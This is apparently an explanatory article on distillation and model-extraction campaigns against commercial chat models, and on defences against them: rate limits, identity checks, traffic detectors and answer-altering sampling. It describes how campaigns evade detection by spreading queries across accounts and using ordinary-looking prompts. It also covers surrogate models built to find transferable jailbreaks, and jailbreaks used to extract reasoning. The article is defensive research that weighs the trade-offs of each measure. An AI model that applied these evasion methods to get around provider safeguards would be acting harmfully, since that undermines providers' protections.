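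Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. The strongest models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Another company's answers can't replace the computing power this takes, because the model has to generate a lot of attempts itself.

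DeepSeek's case supports the doubters, at least for Claude. Sokhansanj observes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's February report, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. It may have collected more from other providers, as the advisory alleges. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a different doubt from Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote an April memo on distillation. He argues that models built this way may not keep up as providers get better at detecting the practice.

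### Copies built to compete

Nobody has reported that any of these companies used a copy to find attacks on the original. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported seeing no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. It described extraction as a risk to the businesses that develop and sell models, but not usually to users.

Anthropic warned that the copies themselves could be misused, because a distilled model probably won't keep the original's safeguards and a government or criminal could use it for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons. Someone who already has a capable model without safeguards has less reason to jailbreak Claude. Such a model might also be poorly suited to finding jailbreaks, since it would have few refusals to overcome, though the surrogates that Angell and colleagues trained on harmless answers did produce attacks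 that transferred better.

When these companies tried to manipulate a model, they wanted to collect more data. The agencies say that DeepSeek used jailbreaks to get models to write out their reasoning, and that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

The campaigns show that someone could collect tens of millions of answers from a closely watched commercial model. They are weak evidence of how many answers an attack requires, because a competitor wants a wide range of skills at the highest possible quality, which takes a lot of data. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are about 550 times the 52,000 prompts that improved transfer for Angell and colleagues, and 28,800 times the 1,000 that improved it for Mu and colleagues against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

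Even a developer who wants to copy capability can sometimes use far less data. In a 2024 project described in the Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained a large Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. The Qwen model was already strong, as an attacker's starting model probably would be.

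Much of what Moonshot and MiniMax collected concerned coding and tool use. A surrogate trained on millions of such exchanges could learn a lot about how Claude writes software but little about when it refuses a request. A much smaller and more varied collection might be more useful to an attacker, although no one has published a comparison.

These campaigns could still affect attacks indirectly. If a company trains a model on a target's answers and publishes the weights, others can use a model that may resemble the target more closely than earlier open models did, without querying the target themselves. How much that would improve transfer is unknown.

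### Why limits on each account fall short

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make, or how many tokens it can use, in a given period. With a daily limit on each account, the most that a group of accounts can collect is

accounts × daily limit × days.

The disclosed campaigns used so many accounts that each one needed to send little traffic. The February campaign made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account, over a period that Anthropic didn't specify. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day.

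That is a normal amount of use. Someone getting help with an essay can send 26 messages in an afternoon. A coding agent can make that many requests in a single task, because it usually sends one after every step.

The next table shows how much 25,000 accounts could have collected in 45 days under different limits, if every account used its full allowance.

| Daily limit per account | Most that 25,000 accounts could collect |
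|---|---|
| 100 exchanges | 112.5 million |
| 26 exchanges | 29 million |
| 10 exchanges | 11 million |
| 3 exchanges | 3.4 million |
| 1 exchange | 1.1 million |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected the average account. Cutting the total by 90% would have required a limit of between two and three a day, which would make Claude useless to most of its customers. Even then, the campaign could have collected about 2.9 million answers, 55 times as many as Angell and colleagues used.

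These averages probably understate how active the accounts were. Anthropic says that operators replaced banned accounts, so many can't have lasted the whole 45 days. If the average account lasted nine days, it sent 128 exchanges a day while it was active. Activity per account also varied between campaigns. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, and if there were 500, each sent an average of 6,800. A moderate limit would have hindered accounts like those, but the Alibaba figures suggest that an organisation with enough resources can spread the same work across more accounts.

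Limits on tokens have a similar problem. If the exchanges in the Alibaba case were as long as Lambert assumed for Moonshot and MiniMax, each account used between 260,000 and 640,000 tokens a day. That is a lot for someone who is only chatting, but a programmer whose agent rereads a large project at every step could easily use as much, and programmers are among the customers providers most want to keep.

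Rate limits still have some effect. They prevent a single account from collecting millions of answers, which forces an operator to obtain and pay for many accounts and gives the provider more chances to notice that the accounts are connected. They also slow collection, which hurts a company racing to copy the newest model before its competitors release something better, but matters less to an attacker who needs tens of thousands of answers and has no deadline.

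### Identity checks and limits across accounts

A provider can also make each account harder to get. Anthropic responded to the February campaigns by tightening checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it said operators had exploited most often. It also began asking some users for identification. They have to show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

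If an identity check works, an operator needs a real person's documents for every account, and someone who has lost one account can't simply open another under a new name. Supplying 25,000 sets of documents would be much harder than supplying 25,000 email addresses. But a check establishes only who opened the account, not who reads the answers or what they do with them. Both Anthropic and the agencies describe resellers that pass on access to other people, and some customers reach the models through cloud platforms and other intermediaries, where the developer may know little about them.

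Requiring ID from every user would be intrusive, and Anthropic says it doesn't do so. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the policy applies to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. This is gentler than an immediate ban. The burden on ordinary users depends on how often the company flags the wrong people.

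Even an accurate system will flag many innocent users if fraud is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its system flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the legitimate ones. It will flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 legitimate ones, so about four out of five people asked for identification will have done nothing wrong. (These are invented numbers, since Anthropic hasn't published its own false positive rate.)

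Users who pass the identity check may still lose access. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they had lost access to their accounts after verifying their identity. Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the report does not connect these users to distillation.

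Providers can also apply limits to groups of accounts that seem to belong together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. Opening more accounts doesn't raise the total allowance if the provider links them to the group. If Anthropic had linked just 250 of the accounts in the Alibaba case, it would have seen a group sending about 6,400 exchanges a day.

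A company with 250 employees could look much the same. Its staff may share a payment method and a network, start work at the same time and use similar prompts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes this point about large business customers and concludes that volume alone can't establish bad intent. The agencies suggest looking at other signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, or usage that is out of proportion to the subscription. But a company that has just bought Claude for its whole staff might show the first sign too.

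Resellers make it even harder to group accounts correctly. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A limit on the whole network would stop both the distillation and those customers' requests. The customers may be breaking Anthropic's terms by using a reseller, but many of them are presumably just trying to use Claude.

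Campaigns can also be spread across several providers and platforms, each of which sees only its own share. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. Security Management reported that Kratsios promised in April that the government would share information about foreign campaigns and help companies coordinate. SecureWorld objects that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this sharing between competitors or what legal protection they would have. Sharing would also give more organisations data about ordinary customers' use of AI. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent distillation completely while companies sell access through APIs.

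All these measures work best against very large collections. At its average rate of 640,000 exchanges a day, the campaign attributed to Alibaba would have gathered 52,000 answers in about two hours. A single business customer could plausibly send that many requests in normal use, so a provider would have to examine the prompts themselves to detect a collection of that size.

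## Detecting extraction in API traffic

A single prompt is rarely enough to detect extraction, because an ordinary user might also ask for a summary of an article or an explanation of a medical term. Most detectors therefore analyze many prompts together and measure how far the collection departs from normal use.

### Distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. For each image a client sent, the detector measured the distance to the nearest stored image from the same client that the target had given the same label. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and the researchers expected the distances for ordinary clients to do the same. After 100 distances, the detector began calculating a statistic between 0 and 1 that falls as the distances depart from a bell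 curve, and it raised an alarm if the statistic fell below a threshold.

Synthetic images break this pattern. The method that Papernot and colleagues used against MetaMind changes every pixel of an existing image by the same amount. If that amount is 10% of the brightness range and no pixel reaches the end of the scale, a new 784-pixel image lies 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 units from the original. Many such images produce a spike at one distance instead of a bell curve. PRADA caught this attack on a digit classifier after 120 queries, about 20 of them synthetic, with no false positives among simulated ordinary clients.

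The right threshold depended on how clients used the classifier. For traffic signs, a threshold high enough to catch every attack also caused many false alarms when a client sent successive photographs of one sign, as the camera in an approaching car would.

Someone who copies a chat model with questions from a public dataset doesn't make each question by slightly changing an earlier one, so there is no spike to detect. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested PRADA's original method on text. The method flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of extraction attempts, which is no better than chance.

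### Comparing a window with normal traffic

Liu and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a small public model converts each prompt into an embedding, a vector that records roughly what the prompt is about. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 incoming embeddings with batches of the same size from past traffic that the provider believes to be normal.

It measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its simplest form, MMD is the distance between the average embedding of the window and the average embedding of normal traffic. But two collections can have the same average and still be very different, so the detector uses a function k(a, b) that is close to 1 when two embeddings are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. If X is the normal batch and Y is the window, then

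MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two terms measure how tightly each collection clusters, and the last measures how much the two overlap. The full expression is still a squared distance between averages, computed after k implicitly maps each embedding to a much longer vector.

In this invented example, each embedding is a single number, the normal batch is 0, 2 and 4, and k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2).

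| Window | Difference between averages | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 4 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.55 |

Every number in the three windows also occurs in normal traffic, so a detector that judged prompts one at a time would find nothing unusual. The last window has a normal average but is suspiciously uniform, and MMD picks this up. (The example counts each prompt's pairing with itself, which the real detector leaves out.)

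Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of MMD² across 1,000 pairs of normal batches, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. It scores each window by averaging its MMD² against 20 normal batches. Using only one batch gave a false positive rate of 5.3%, close to the 5% the threshold implies, and averaging over 20 reduced it to 0.3%.

The researchers tested 14 pairings of extraction prompts with normal prompts. The extraction prompts came from four published methods, including the one Birch and colleagues used on ChatGPT. These methods are designed to copy a model's skills or knowledge, and the researchers did not test whether the copies would help anyone attack the original. The next table shows how often three detectors raised an alarm as the share of extraction prompts in a window increased. The researchers adapted PRADA to text, and Mahalanobis distance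 is a standard measure of how unusual a data point is.

| Extraction prompts in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

MMD was clearly the best of the seven detectors in the study, and *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* includes it among the defences it compares. But the test was easier than detecting extraction in a provider's real traffic. Only one of the 14 pairings used real chat prompts as normal traffic, all of them about medicine. The others used narrow collections such as film reviews or news stories, which are easy to tell apart from Wikipedia sentences. In the pairing based on Birch and colleagues' method, the normal prompts were plain SQuAD questions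 and the extraction prompts put such questions in a fixed template. MMD caught every one of those windows, even at 5%, but it may have detected only the template.

The detector also needs large windows. In a test on five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of windows in which 5% of prompts were for extraction when each window held 1,500 prompts, but only 1.2% when each held 100. The accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged 26 exchanges a day and about 1,150 in total. At that rate, one account would take 58 days to fill a window of 1,500, and most would stop before then. The provider would have to combine prompts from many accounts, which adds other people's traffic and lowers the share of extraction prompts.

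The reference traffic must also be free of extraction prompts. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of normal windows and almost none of the windows that were 5% extraction, because it had been fitted to that mixture as its baseline. If a campaign has been querying a provider for months, the provider may not have a clean sample.

### Results on real conversations

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, by independent researcher Khilar (2026), tested the MMD detector on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. The thresholds were meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but MMD gave them in 11.6%. Real users' interests change from week to week, so a threshold based on past traffic soon becomes inaccurate.

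MMD detected 60% of campaigns that used generated maths problems, 32% of those that used coding tasks, and 1% of those that used Alpaca, a broad set of everyday instructions. No other detector in that comparison caught more than 1% of the Alpaca campaigns. This low detection rate on broad prompts matters for surrogate attacks because Angell and colleagues and Mu and colleagues trained their surrogates on broad, harmless prompts. Someone building a surrogate to find jailbreaks may not need to ask repeatedly about one particular skill, as someone stealing that skill must.

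Khilar also designed a detector that looks for groups of accounts whose prompts differ from normal traffic in the same way. On 17 weeks of conversations not used to design it, the detector caught every maths campaign and 57% of campaigns that mixed in an equal number of natural prompts, with false alarms in 1.9% of weeks. But the campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts observed, far more than a large provider would face. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a low false alarm rate with a good chance of catching them.

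These methods also don't reveal why a group of accounts is asking about the same thing. One of Khilar's detectors caught 86% of the maths campaigns in the same 17 weeks. But it also raised an alarm in 87% of weeks when a simulated customer used ten accounts to run a standard maths test, an ordinary way to evaluate a model before buying access.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

As with identity checks, a detector that seldom makes mistakes can still flag mostly innocent people if extraction is rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's million accounts are extracting the model, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented, although 0.1% is also the upper limit that Anthropic gives for its own distillation classifiers.)

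| | Extracting | Not extracting |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |

The detector flags about 1,090 accounts, and only 8% of them belong to attackers. Catching all 100 attackers would raise that share to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. When attacks are rare, reducing false positives raises the share much more than catching the last few attackers.

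Repeated testing adds false positives. If the detector checks every account weekly and its mistakes are independent from week to week, it will wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary accounts at least once a year. The 0.3% that Liu and colleagues measured applies to one window, so it also understates the share of ordinary accounts that repeated checks would flag.

An independent second check would help a lot. If it catches 90% of the guilty accounts among the 1,090 flagged and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones, 81 guilty and 10 innocent accounts remain, so 89% are guilty. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. For example, a check on prompts and a check on shared payment details could both wrongly flag a company that runs the same test from many accounts.

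### When extraction looks like ordinary use

No detector that sees only prompts can distinguish attackers from ordinary users if both groups' prompts follow exactly the same distribution. It will flag both groups at the same rate, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary users will catch only 0.1% of these attackers.

Khilar extends the argument to groups of accounts. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, a group of innocent accounts behaves exactly like the campaign. A detector that catches the campaign with probability p must also raise a false alarm with probability p in those weeks. Its overall false alarm rate α is therefore at least πp, so p can be no more than α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no detector can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time.

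*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves that, for a class of decision trees and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence that only watches queries can stop extraction while letting ordinary clients use the model freely. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, but it shows that extraction can be hard to stop for reasons other than poor detector design.

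The argument's weak point is its premise, because prompts that look ordinary may not teach a copy what the attacker wants. Khilar trained a small model with little mathematical ability on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from each kind of campaign. The easily detected maths campaign raised the model's score on a maths test by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, less than half as much.

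A slightly larger model that already had some mathematical ability gained 9.8 points from just 100 maths prompts, and natural-looking prompts worked equally well. The model seems to have learned mainly how to format its answers. An attacker who starts with a capable open model and wants a better tool for finding jailbreaks is probably closer to this case, so disguising the prompts may do little to reduce what that attacker gains. But Khilar measured maths scores, and nobody seems to have measured how disguising the prompts affects how well attacks transfer.

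Resellers can get ordinary prompts even more easily, because their customers write them for their own purposes and the resellers can keep the answers. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of a network that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day.

### What prompts don't show

The usual reply to the indistinguishability argument is that providers can see much more than prompts. They know how much each account sends, when it sends it, who pays and which network it uses. The argument doesn't cover this information, because two sets of accounts can send identical prompts and still differ in all these ways. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), existing industry detection relies mainly on this kind of information, as Anthropic did for its February accusations.

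Some campaigns are detectable by volume alone. According to Khilar, the largest campaign Anthropic has reported made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through just over 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. Anthropic linked the accounts by the fixed prompt they all used.

Timing can connect accounts that send little traffic and no suspicious prompts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) considers an operator with eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the full answer, and then switches to another account. If the programs never pause, exactly eight of the accounts are busy at any moment.

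If forty unrelated users are each busy 20% of the time, eight are busy on average, but the number varies, with a variance of 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4. Dividing the variance of this number by the sum of the individual accounts' variances gives 1 for unrelated users and 0 for the eight programs. Real programs pause between requests, so their ratio is above 0 but still well below 1.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given 20% of them, Khilar used timing to rank all other accounts by how likely they were to belong to the campaign. For several common ways of dividing requests among accounts, a campaign account ranked above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time after 20 minutes of traffic. This ranking complements prompt monitoring. In Khilar's earlier study, one content detector found only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, but at least 94%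 of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign.

Without a lead, the search for simulated campaigns failed on real production traffic. Some ways of organising requests leave no timing pattern. A company that spreads one work queue over several accounts produces the same timing pattern as a campaign, so timing can show that accounts share software but not what they use it for.

Linking accounts works much better against companies that collect millions of answers than against a lone attacker. The 1,000 prompts that improved attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in Mu and colleagues' study could come from one account with a valid payment card, sending a few dozen requests a day for a month, and there would be no other accounts to link it to. A provider may have a better chance of detecting such an attacker's jailbreaks than the training prompts that came before them.

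### The cost to privacy

Monitoring prompts across accounts affects every user, because the provider has to embed everyone's prompts, keep a sample of past traffic for comparison, and combine data from unrelated customers. Embeddings are designed to preserve what a prompt is about, so they aren't anonymous. Khilar notes that pooled statistics can also leak information about users.

Liu and colleagues recommend that providers limit how long they keep the data and who can see it, have people review cases before enforcement, and give users a clear way to appeal. But human review also intrudes on users' privacy. In the invented example above, employees would have to look into about 1,000 innocent accounts to find 90 guilty ones, and they could hardly judge a flagged account without reading its prompts.

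Timing analysis is less intrusive than reading prompts because it needs only two timestamps per request. Payment details are sensitive, but providers already hold them for billing. A provider can reasonably start with these signals and read prompts only when the signals point to a particular group of accounts, especially since nobody has shown publicly that pooled prompt monitoring works when campaign accounts are rare. However, this approach would miss a lone attacker whose account gives the provider no reason to read its prompts.

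Privacy and monitoring conflict if users encrypt their prompts so that even the provider can't read them. *HE-OFT* (2026), a study of training models on encrypted data, points out that query monitoring then stops working.

### Responses short of a ban

Because so many flagged accounts may be innocent, a provider might prefer a response that does less harm when a flag is wrong. One option in Khilar's study of query monitoring is to slow a suspicious group of accounts at random times and see whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test exposed every campaign that shifted its work in response, but it also flagged legitimate teams with automatic backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The full test took twelve weeks.

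Another option is to make suspicious queries require more computation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) required a user's computer to solve a puzzle before it could read each batch of answers. The server supplies a piece of text, and the computer must find an ending that makes the text's hash, the output of a standard scrambling function, start with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check a solution in a single step.

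The server sets the puzzle difficulty, k, by estimating how much a user's queries have revealed about the model. Dziedzic and colleagues trained 50 to 250 classifiers on different parts of the target's training data and measured how much they disagreed about each query. More disagreement suggests a more revealing answer. Users whose estimated total stays close to a typical customer's get easy puzzles, and the difficulty rises quickly for everyone else.

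The puzzles were tested on classifiers for four image datasets and were allowed to roughly double an ordinary user's total time at most. The table shows how long it took to get all the answers for three of the datasets, before and after adding the puzzles.

| Classifier | Ordinary user | Copier using unrelated photographs | Copier using ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74 → 84 seconds | 74 → 21,283 seconds | 59 → 67 seconds |
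| House numbers | 833 → 859 seconds | 833 → 33,413 seconds | 278 → 286 seconds |
| Ten kinds of object | 148 → 182 seconds | 148 → 23,921 seconds | 132 → 163 seconds |

Simulated ordinary users waited 3% to 23% longer, well within the limit, but they sent random images of the kind the classifier was built for. Real customers with unusual needs would probably get harder puzzles, and people with slow computers would wait longer for the same answers.

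Copiers who used unrelated photographs needed 40 to 289 times as long. Those who used ordinary images were slowed no more than customers were, and they made the most accurate copy of each classifier in the table, with accuracies between 91.7% and 99.5%. Proof of work, like detectors that read prompts, therefore fails to single out copiers whose queries look like customers' queries. The experiments measured only how good the copies were, not whether attacks on them transferred.

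Applying the method to a frontier language model would require another way to estimate what each answer reveals, since training dozens of such models just to set puzzles would be far too expensive. The penalties would also have to be much larger, because the longest delay in the table is a little over nine hours on one computer, which an attacker could easily tolerate.

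## Altering answers to spoil or mark a copy

Instead of slowing answers down with proof of work, a provider can alter their text so that people can still use them but a model trained on them learns less. Most research on this defence concerns the theft of skills, mainly in mathematics, so it leaves open how well the defence works against surrogate attacks.

### Choosing tokens that teach badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) changes how the target picks each token. Ideally, the provider would train a copy on each token the target might write next, check how that affected the copy's performance on some task, and favour the tokens that lowered it. The provider doesn't have the attacker's model, so it uses a small proxy model instead. Even then, a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow.

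Savani and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only two versions of the proxy. The provider works out once which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on the task, and saves a second version with that change. If the worsened version finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token would push the proxy in the same bad direction. The score for each token x is

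Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the proxy's weights, g for the direction that increases its errors, and ε for the size of the step. The target then samples each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

where p(x) is the target's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and λ sets how strongly the provider spoils the text. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. Here is an invented example at temperature 1:

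| Token | Target's probability | Δ | Probability at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | −1 | 38.9% | 1.4% |
| thus | 30% | 0 | 32.1% | 5.1% |
| fiber | 10% | 2 | 29.0% | 93.5% |

A small λ mostly reshuffles reasonable words, while a large one fills the answer with nonsense.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a target with 7 billion parameters that reasons step by step through maths problems. The proxy was a Qwen model and the copy a Llama model, so the defence had to work on a model family it wasn't tuned for. They compared it with raising the temperature. In one test, antidistillation sampling made the copy worse than an untrained model while the target's accuracy was still 70%, whereas a high temperature did so only after the target's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

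In sample answers like those customers would get, the reasoning was readable apart from a few stray words when the target's accuracy was 82%. At about 71%, one answer began by repeating "fiber" and stating that the model handled only XML-RPC requests, then solved the problem correctly.

### Copies that adapt

Those copies trained on every answer equally. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also tested an adaptive copy, which gave more weight to the answers that helped it most and sent no extra queries. They tested a defence of their own that needs less compute, called product of experts, which blends the target's token probabilities with those of a small proxy model. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MATH is a harder set.

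| Test and defence | Target's accuracy | Ordinary copy | Adaptive copy | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
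| MATH, product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

Antidistillation sampling looks effective against the ordinary copy on GSM8K, where it lowered the target's score by 5 points and the copy's by 23. But it lowered the adaptive copy's score by only about 5 points, roughly as much as the target's. The tradeoff was better on MATH, where the target lost less than a point and the adaptive copy lost about two.

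Allouah and colleagues' model of the contest helps explain why adaptation works so well. Let v be how much a copy would learn from an answer. The provider's best response is to multiply each answer's probability by e^(−λv), where λ sets how strongly it suppresses useful answers. The copier's best response is to multiply each answer's training weight by e^(ηv), where η sets how selective the copier is. The two factors multiply to e^((η−λ)v), so they cancel when η equals λ. A real copier has to estimate v and can reweight only the answers it has, so it undoes only part of the damage.

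A competitor would probably also train the copy further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) measured two copies' average accuracy on three maths tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The low, mild and high settings of antidistillation sampling cut the target's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value.

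| Answers used to train the copy | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

The results for this defence are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. For Qwen, RL removed the damage from the low and mild settings, but it also removed nearly all the benefit of copying, which left the defence with almost nothing to prevent. After RL, the model scored 40.3% without any of the target's answers and 40.6% with unaltered ones.

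Llama is the more informative case, because unaltered answers still gave it an extra 3.6 points after RL. The defence still worked there, and even at the low setting the copy scored two points lower than it would have without the target's answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the copy may simply have had a worse teacher. Weaker settings had no noticeable effect on the copy, and the researchers doubt that any provider would accept even a 10% loss of accuracy.

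### Retraining, rewriting and simpler edits

Antidistillation sampling slows the target because the proxy must run alongside it. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by retraining the target's final layer. The training kept final answers correct while pushing the token probabilities in the reasoning as far as possible from a proxy's. It took only 100 steps, and the target then ran at its normal speed. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, for one target and two copies of it.

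| Test | Target | Llama copy | Gemma copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

These are the best published numbers for any of the defences here, but the test was easy because both copies had only about a billion parameters and neither adapted to the defence. Accuracy also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. In a successful case, the target added expressions of doubt and redundant checks. In a case that Li and colleagues call a rare failure, it wrote meaningless reasoning in a mixture of languages before giving the right answer. The defence is also hard to tune, since making it about three times stronger than the default reduced the accuracy of both target and copy to nearly zero.

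DOGe and product of experts both made copies worse, even though DOGe pushes the target's probabilities away from a proxy's and product of experts pulls them closer. Researchers therefore don't yet seem to have settled what makes an answer easy to learn from.

Another approach, trace rewriting, edits the reasoning after the target has written it. Allouah and colleagues tested Ma and colleagues' (2026) version and found that it could significantly reduce the quality of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes two related techniques, one that instructs a language model to produce reasoning that is less useful for distillation and one that changes tokens afterwards to increase a proxy's errors. Its own method changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, to keep the rest coherent and make the changes harder to notice.

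Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested simpler edits that a provider could apply to any finished answer. The copy, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a larger Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts. These are the scores on a maths test, with most of the target's scores worked out from the percentage losses that Jiang reports:

| Edit | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% |
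| Heaviest paraphrasing | 72.2% | 69.4% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 75.2% | 67.4% |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6% | 31.4% |

The first three edits hurt the target's users more than the copy. Only removing the reasoning seriously damaged the copy, and it also ruined the target's own score. On programming, however, the copy scored slightly higher than before. Jiang concludes that a correct answer that keeps its information remains useful for training, however the provider words it.

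That conclusion may be too broad. The copy started as a capable model from the target's own family, and Jiang's main results don't include the copy's score before training. The copy may have learned little from the target's answers, in which case the edits had little to prevent.

### What "lossless" sampling preserves

All these methods change the answers that individual customers receive. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) controls the random numbers a model uses to pick tokens, without changing the model itself. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same prompt with the same seed produces the same answer.

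The provider sorts prompts into topics and counts how many each account has sent on each topic. The topic and the count determine the seed, so an account's third question about fractions gets the same seed as every other account's third question about fractions. Someone who spreads similar questions over many accounts will get many similar answers.

The guarantee is that every answer an account receives comes from the same probability distribution as it would without the defence, and that the account's answers are independent of one another. The guarantee applies to each account taken alone, whether it belongs to a customer or an attacker. It assumes that the provider never gives an account the same seed twice and keeps the key to its random number generator secret, so that the numbers behave like truly random ones.

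The defence makes the answers given to different accounts no longer independent. It is therefore lossless for ordinary users only if each of them has one account and doesn't combine answers with anyone else. Suppose a researcher uses 50 new accounts to ask the same question once each, to find out how much the model's answers vary. Under the full version of the defence, all 50 answers would be identical, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model always gives that answer.

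If K accounts send T prompts each, the error from learning on a limited sample normally shrinks as 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defence, which ignores the content of the prompts, the extra accounts contribute only duplicates, so the error shrinks as 1/√T. With 50 accounts, the error is about seven times as large as it would be without the defence. For real prompts, the protection depends on the copier asking about few topics compared with the number of accounts, and it weakens as the number of topics grows.

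Diao and colleagues tested the method on copies of a large Qwen model, using ten wordings of every question. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Test and copy | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Lossless sampling | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
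| MATH, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

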